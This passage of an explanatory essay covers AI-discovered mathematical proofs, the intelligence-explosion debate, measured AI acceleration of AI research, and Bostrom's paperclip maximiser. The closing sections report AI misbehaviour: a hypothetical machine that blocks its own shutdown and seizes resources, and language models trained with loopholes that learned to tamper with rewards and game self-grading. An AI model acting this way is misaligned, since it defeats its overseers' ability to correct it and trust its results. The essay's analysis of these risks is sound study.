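steps. The fraction that multiplies *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks very slowly, however. With a million guests it is still about 0.97, taking logarithms to base 2 and the unstated constant as 1. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's own choices that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input. Since nobody can use the algorithm to plan a party, most of its value lies in what people learn from it.

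An Anthropic model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied Lean proofs. OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider confirmed that its Lean statement expresses the intended result. Anthropic's paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts" on Hexagon, a repository that mathematicians set up in October.

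People closed much of that gap quickly. By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, though with worse bounds. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's version. Less than four weeks later, Siggy (2026) outlined the argument in a blog post, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

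These proofs are strong evidence that people could understand the result, but weak evidence that people were about to find it. Until October, most specialists had good reason to look for consequences of the hypothesis rather than an algorithm that would refute it. Anyone who started work on 27 October knew that such an algorithm existed and had two examples to study.

### The Unique Games proof

In a unique game, a player colours the points of a network. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that even when some colouring obeys nearly all the rules, finding one that obeys just a small fraction of them can be intractable. If he is right, it is also intractable to do even slightly better than the standard approximations on many practical problems of scheduling or dividing things up.

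On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate, one of 377 results it published that day across 722 papers. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet.

He quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply, and many of the citations were irrelevant. Proofs in this area usually need a code, which writes a colour as a long string of bits so that testing only a few bits catches most errors. A standard choice is the "long code", which lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour. OpenAI's proof instead used a new, recursively constructed code, which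 Moshkovitz described as "some alien craziness".

That sounds like the aliens Rees had in mind, although most of her complaints were about the writing. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what the proof's central device was meant to achieve, it put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist, and that people had a lot to learn from "the aliens". Gasarch reports that by 18 October Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. Gasarch still expected human understanding to come later, predicting that people would need time to read the proofs, repair them if necessary and write enlightening accounts.

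Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumours of an AI proof on 11 September, before the release. He and two colleagues then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. People who know the problem this thoroughly are well placed to work out what the new code does. If they still can't after several years, Rees's view will look much stronger.

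### A proof of 250,000 pages

The most awkward result for Deutsch is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved a more general form of it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long.

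Alpöge posted a four-page note with it, but no proof of the usual kind. According to Cutts's *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), the models had drafted a 250,000-page proof, which Alpöge considered slop and chose not to post. A mathematician who read a page an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years to finish it. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes many AI-powered proofs as too big for people to digest.

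Deutsch would count this as a shortage of time and memory, which people can overcome with tools. He could add that the draft is probably much longer than it needs to be, and that somebody may find a short idea inside it, as O'Donnell and others did with 3-SAT. That may well happen, but it's also possible that no short account exists and every proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for one person to take in. People would then know that the hypothesis is true and could check any step, but nobody could say why it is true. After two weeks, no one can tell which is the case.

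Some philosophers would solve the problem by changing what counts as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must give them insight. They have a good point about what mathematicians want. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

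If an argument must be understandable to count as a proof, then "people can understand every proof" is true by definition, whatever machines do. Jennings protects his theory in the same way when he suggests that an output nobody can explain isn't intelligent. Neither definition changes what the models found. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis for another theorem can now use it, whether or not philosophers call the 17.4 million lines a proof.

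### Authors who don't understand their own papers

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to change the rules of one of their most important conferences, the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), because of machine-made results. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason for the 2027 rules is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The organisers feared talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

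They therefore require authors to sign their papers, limit each author to five submissions, and make the submissions public. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's call for papers, the video must be 20 to 30 minutes long and all listed authors must be human. The two previous conferences each received about 800 papers. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665, even with the new limits.

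The rules are evidence that a result can now be discovered and checked without anyone understanding it. People have to do the work of understanding it afterwards, and there may be too few of them. The rules are not evidence that the papers are impossible to understand, since an author who knows little about a field may submit something that an expert could explain in an afternoon. The video requirement would make no sense if the organisers thought nobody could understand the papers.

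The mathematician Terence Tao has a related worry about OpenAI's October release. When a person tries to solve a problem, the work usually produces new methods, partial results and colleagues who know the subject better. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports Tao's view that companies were now harvesting solutions at large scale "in an unsustainable fashion", leaving fields less fertile than the slower method would have. Quanta also quotes an anonymous joke comparing the release to publishing the last ten minutes of 500 films that nobody had seen. If people stop learning the subjects in which machines make discoveries, they could lose the ability to understand new proofs, even if those proofs are within the limits of the human mind.

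### What Deutsch would accept

The gap in discovery is now very large in parts of mathematics. Some of the problems OpenAI's model solved in its October results had occupied specialists for decades, yet each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model failed on the vast majority of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried.

Specialists had also been confidently wrong about some of the answers. The school method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and computer scientists had spent more than fifty years looking for the smallest possible exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. In November OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson was more surprised that a proof existed than by the number, because he had never expected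 that ruling out 2 would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

In September 2025, a year before most of these results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch what would convince him that a machine could really think. Altman suggested an AI model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

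In mathematics, the 2026 proofs meet part of that standard. The models solved hard problems and, when asked, could often explain parts of a proof more clearly than the original paper had. These explanations may not describe how the model found the proof, but human mathematicians also tidy up their accounts afterwards. The models have done less to satisfy the "why", because people had posed all these famous problems, and explained why they mattered, long before the models worked on them.

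Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who denied that AI can be creative because no AI has independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this frantic goalpost-moving. The criticism may be fair to his colleague, but it isn't fair to Deutsch, who had agreed before any of these proofs existed to a test that included the choice of problem.

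The test also can't detect the kind of mind Deutsch thinks impossible, because a machine passes only if it tells a story that Deutsch can follow. Suppose a machine produced a theory of quantum gravity whose predictions always came true, but no physicist could make sense of it even after the machine had spent decades teaching it. The machine would fail Altman's test, and Deutsch could call it an oracle that explains nothing, while Rees would call it an example of what he meant.

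Nothing of that sort has happened in mathematics. Experts who had a few weeks and a proof of manageable length have mostly been able to follow it, which is modest evidence for Deutsch's view. But the proofs are only months old, and they all answer questions that people were able to ask. A machine that chose its own questions might find some that no person would have thought of, and mathematicians have not yet tried to understand answers to questions like that.

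## The intelligence explosion and the evidence of 2026

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the model that found it any better at finding proofs. Research on AI is different, because a machine that does it well can improve its own successors. I. J. Good based his forecast of an intelligence explosion on this difference:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
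2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Even if a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would not have to follow. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one 5 per cent better than itself, and the gains keep halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than 22 per cent better than the first. The gains could also stay the same size while each one took twice as long as the last.

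In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing and an average person differed fairly little in design ability, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do his work.

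### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom made the argument more precise in *Superintelligence* with an equation:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power here means the quality-adjusted design effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Yudkowsky used the same term for a different quantity, measured in bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

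With these definitions, nothing could refute the equation. The distance a car travels likewise always equals the fuel it used divided by the fuel it used per kilometre. That becomes informative when a driver measures her car's consumption one week and uses it to predict how far a full tank will take her the next. Bostrom's equation would be informative if someone measured recalcitrance in one period and used it to forecast the growth of intelligence in the next. If people work out recalcitrance only afterwards, "intelligence grew quickly because recalcitrance was low" explains no more than "dormitive virtue" does.

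Economists have measured something like recalcitrance for computer chips, because they can count both transistors and researchers. Nobody has measured it for intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

### One equation, three futures

Suppose that an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*. If each gain makes the next one easier or harder, the rate depends on some other power of *I*. With convenient units, and a starting intelligence of 1, the general case is

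$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^p, \qquad I(0) = 1$$

For any *p* other than 1, the solution is

$$I(t) = \bigl(1 + (1-p)\,t\bigr)^{1/(1-p)}$$

and for *p* = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, *e*ᵗ.

| *p* | Recalcitrance | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | rises with the square root of *I* | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | stays constant | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
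| 2 | falls in proportion to 1/*I* | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no finite value |

All three machines improve themselves and satisfy Good's premises. One more than doubles its intelligence by *t* = 1, while another's intelligence grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. The machines differ only in *p*, and the meaning of "intelligence" does not determine its value. Early data may not be enough to determine it either, because at *t* = 0.1 the machines' intelligence levels are within 1 per cent of one another.

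The value of *p* also depends on how people measure intelligence. If they record the logarithm of *I*, the exponential in the middle row becomes a straight line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time still does so on a logarithmic scale, but a benchmark capped at 100 per cent could never show it.

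Bostrom's most dramatic model has *p* = 2. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value before 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computing systems had historically doubled in capacity every eighteen months while the effort of improving them stayed roughly constant.

Thorstad objects both to treating hardware growth as growth in intelligence and to assuming that it took constant effort. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. And by 2014, chip makers needed eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to keep up the same pace of doubling.

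The objection about effort is weaker than it seems. Capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If machines had done the research, and their output had grown in proportion to their capacity, *p* would have been about 1.8 instead of 2, which still leads to infinite growth in a finite time. Thorstad's better objection is that growth in transistors isn't the same as growth in intelligence.

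### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the assumptions about growth, and gives five reasons.

Thorstad first argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof. Most of them expect growth to continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so the claim that it will happen faster needs very strong evidence. Thorstad also warns against extrapolating steep curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is somewhat more than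 eight billion.

This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of infinity, but a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast of a few years of rapid growth. The population curve was fairly accurate for more than a decade after von Foerster published it. People who have to prepare for powerful machines may care more about the next ten years than about where growth levels off.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks the same will happen in AI research, whoever does it, because the difficulty lies in the problems.

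He is probably right that new ideas will get harder to find, but an explosion could happen anyway. Imagine a laboratory whose researchers are all copies of one program. Each time they double the program's efficiency, the laboratory can run twice as many copies. If each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last, it takes *k*/2 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *k* is 1.5, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, and in theory there is no limit to the number of doublings within four years. If *k* is 3, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven.

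Thorstad's examples show that *k* is greater than 1, but it would have to be greater than 2 to prevent acceleration in this laboratory. For chips, it was about 1.14. However, copies may duplicate one another's work or compete for the same equipment. If twice as many copies get only 1.4 times as much done, progress slows whenever *k* is above 1.4. The dispute is therefore about the value of *k* and how much more gets done when the number of copies doubles. Researchers can try to estimate both, and neither is a measure of intelligence.

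His next concern is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's formula, if machines can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, and one slow step can delay everything else. A tenfold increase in the pace of AI research would still be a very large change. The most likely bottleneck is the computing power for experiments, because an AI that has a thousand ideas a day may have only enough chips to test ten of them.

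No growth process can avoid physical limits forever. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a circuit overheats if engineers push too much energy through it. But such limits apply to hardware more than to algorithms, and they may lie far above the human level. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that the world's unpredictability does limit intelligence, but that nothing suggests humans are close to those limits. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually bend any such growth curve into an S shape, but say that nobody knows when this would begin for AI research.

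Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. In chess, however, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale, because a program that gains 400 Elo points a year also improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every year. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to supply a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and says none has.

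### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the explosion for weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. Hanson accepted that growth could accelerate. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunters, about every thousand years when they were farmers, and about every fifteen years under industry. He thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. He expected many competing firms to share this growth, because each would depend on the others' tools and discoveries. He also thought useful machines would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge.

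Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Humans had improved technology for centuries without being able to redesign their own minds, so the intelligence producing the improvements had stayed roughly constant. Once a mind could improve itself, he argued, its progress should either stop quickly or accelerate rapidly. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

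In the imaginary laboratory, the pace is exactly steady when the strength *k* is 2, but it would also look steady for a long time if *k* were close to 2. If *k* is 1.9, each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, so the pace takes about fourteen doublings to double.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky turned out to be clearly right about the years since their debate. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, each with thousands of staff and enormous spending on equipment, much as Hanson expected. But their systems acquired most of their knowledge through general training methods rather than having it entered fact by fact, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. No machine had done significant AI research when the two debated, so they argued mainly from analogies with evolution, farming and industry.

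### If the first AGI is already universal

Some of Deutsch's followers object to the idea of an intelligence explosion on other grounds. They argue that if every AGI is a universal explainer, the first one can already understand anything that can be understood. No later model could be better in kind. It could only know more, and it would have to create that knowledge by guessing and criticising, as people do.

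But universality didn't prevent computers from improving. The machines of the late 1940s were universal, apart from their limited memory, and so is a modern phone, which is many millions of times as fast. Engineers have also found much better algorithms for these machines. The growth equation requires only that each machine find the next improvement sooner than its predecessor would, even if both can understand the same things.

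Knowledge can also speed up its own growth. Printing and controlled experiments helped people learn much faster without changing the human brain. An AGI that discovered better ways to train and organise its copies would be adding only to its knowledge, but the result could still be explosive. Deutsch's theory does count against one version of the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is as incomprehensible to the previous one as people are to mice. But he thinks today's AI programs aren't universal explainers, so his theory sets no limit on what they can contribute to AI research now.

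### Tenfold a year

By 2025, people who agreed that AI companies were using AI in their research still disagreed about what this meant. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that a Georgetown University think tank held that July. Some observers expected fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others saw a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Several organisations have since published measurements.

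AI was improving quickly even before AI did much of the research. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5-fold), higher spending on computing (about 2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold) to estimate the growth of what they call "effective compute". The result is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At this rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade.

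The figure for algorithms is the least certain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how much capability each tenfold increase in effective compute brings. If equal gains in capability need ever larger multiples of effective compute, progress could be slow despite that growth.

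Tenfold growth every year is exponential, so it is not yet an explosion in the sense used in the bottom row of the table. In an explosion, the annual growth factor would rise from ten to perhaps thirty and then a hundred, because AI was doing more of the work.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence of such a rise comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

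METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

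METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

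If AI did double the overall pace, it must have helped the researchers by much more than a factor of two. With Genewein and colleagues' figures, doubling the pace means that effective compute grows about 127-fold (11.25²) a year. Hardware and spending still contribute a factor of 3.75, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of about 34 instead of 3. Measured in doublings, algorithmic progress is then about 3.2 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gets 2.5 to 3 by similar reasoning and works with a range of 2 to 3.

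Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing fixed, output triples only when labour rises ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold to allow for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the help they get from internal models at about twelvefold.

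Both figures are fairly weak evidence. The tenfold figure depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them. Cotra's model does show that progress can speed up despite severe bottlenecks and steeply diminishing returns.

### One speed-up or the start of many

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the faster rise. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Both companies' trends were roughly straight before and after the change, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning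 a year later than OpenAI.

Epoch AI reached a compatible conclusion about the earlier change. It fitted four measures of capability with eight kinds of growth curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Three of the measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

If Anthropic has had a single boost from a new training method, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI's help with research is compounding, the rate should rise again during 2027 without a matching rise in computing power. One doubling of the pace is too little evidence to distinguish the two explanations, for the same reason that the three curves in the table look alike near the start.

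OpenAI's data pose a similar problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses how well 13 of the company's models, before their final training, predict unseen text from its own code. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

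A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, and when it solved the problem, around March 2026, two years of human research took effect at once. Other measures didn't change course at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the measure also leaves out the effects of the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

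### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to having invested more and used more computing power. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that Argon's documentation lists the company's warning levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached".

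A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more help to keep the same pace, and AI may have supplied that help. Progress would then have been slower without AI, even though the index shows no acceleration. But the October statement rested on a measured trend, which is much stronger evidence than an interview. The two companies show that extensive use of AI in research doesn't automatically cause an intelligence explosion.

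### Longer tasks

METR also publishes what may be the best answer to Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

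The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So time horizons do grow exponentially, but Thorstad could still deny that intelligence does.

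### Whether the explosion needs the word "intelligence"

Good's original claim is hard to test because he gave neither a unit nor a date. A modern version doesn't need the word "intelligence". For example, if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a tenfold saving takes about 25 months. A believer in the explosion could predict that the next tenfold saving will take twelve months and the one after that nine, while spending on chips and the number of human researchers grow no faster than before. If the next saving took thirty months, the prediction would be wrong.

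Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for doubled progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. Cotra read METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.

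In these versions, "research output" could replace "intelligence" without loss, but they are forecasts only of faster AI research. A company could build machines that were extraordinarily good at making training cheaper but no better than before at medicine, diplomacy or war. Anyone who expects the explosion to end in superintelligence must also assume that gains in one field will carry over to most others. The word "intelligence" implies that they will, through the same common cause that makes scores on different benchmarks rise together.

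The evidence for an intelligence explosion is mixed, even within AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. If choosing what to study next takes the same kind of judgement, people will still have to do the slowest step of the research, even if AI speeds up the coding.

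## The paperclip maximiser and whether intelligence would correct its own goals

An intelligence explosion would determine how capable machines become, but not what they use their abilities for. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is about a machine with enormous abilities and a trivial aim.

A company puts a superintelligent machine in charge of a paperclip factory and gives it a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine improves the factory, then acquires more factories, metal and energy to make more paperclips. It stops anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. Eventually it converts the whole Earth into paperclips and starts on the rest of the universe. It kills people without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it can use and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

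Bostrom first told the paperclip story in 2003. In *Superintelligence* he considered an obvious fix, which is to ask for exactly a million paperclips. But a machine that reasons with probabilities can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might use up the world's resources on recounting. In another example, a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. Anthropic's models produced their 17.4-million-line proof of the hypothesis without doing anything like that. A machine can evidently solve a very hard problem without being a maximiser, and Bostrom's stories depend on a mind that would give up everything else for a slightly better chance of success.

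Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?*, an October 2026 essay by Erik J. Larson, holds that thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about people's intuitions and fears. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes a similar view of stories in which AI develops a will to survive and seizes resources. Larson also discusses much older thought experiments, including those of Leibniz and Newton. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around in, like a mill, where a visitor would find only parts pushing other parts. Newton saw an apple fall and wondered whether the same force was pulling on the Moon.

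Newton's speculation became physics because he could attach numbers to it. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be about 1/3,600 of the apple's, and it is. The paperclip story has no numbers from which to estimate how likely such a machine is. Larson's criticism of it is therefore fair when the story is used as a forecast. But the story can also serve as a counterexample to the assumption, which some people make, that a mind far more intelligent than ours would have to be kinder too. One coherent description of such a mind that isn't kinder would refute that assumption, whatever fears inspired the description.

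### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any" final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" here to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

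Chess programs illustrate the idea. They look ahead and score each position they could reach. If an engineer reversed the sign of every score, the program would use the same search to find losing moves. Hutter's AIXI is similar, because its formula works for any reward.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. It doesn't imply that engineers choose goals at random or that intelligent machines with strange goals will be common. It is also nearly true by definition, since intelligence here is skill at achieving goals, which doesn't include choosing them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence complicates this a little because it covers "virtually all domains of interest". Ethics interests many people, so a superintelligence should be better at moral philosophy than any philosopher, though it might use that skill only to win arguments.

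In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. This is a reasonable guess, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict it. A language model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing and then practised thousands of kinds of task is unlikely to have a single simple goal. However, a complex set of goals could leave out concern for people, just as a simple one could.

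### Loading the right goal

Value loading is the task of giving a machine the goals its makers intend. Bostrom pointed out that a programmer can't simply type in "happiness", because the program would need a definition in terms of operations it can carry out. If the definition were slightly wrong, the machine might satisfy it by doing something terrible, such as putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brain.

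Engineers now mostly train goals into machines instead of writing them down. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the intended goal and a different goal would earn the same reward in every training situation, the rewards don't favour learning one over the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

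Language models make the same kind of mistake. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a reward the model could tamper with and a task on which it graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

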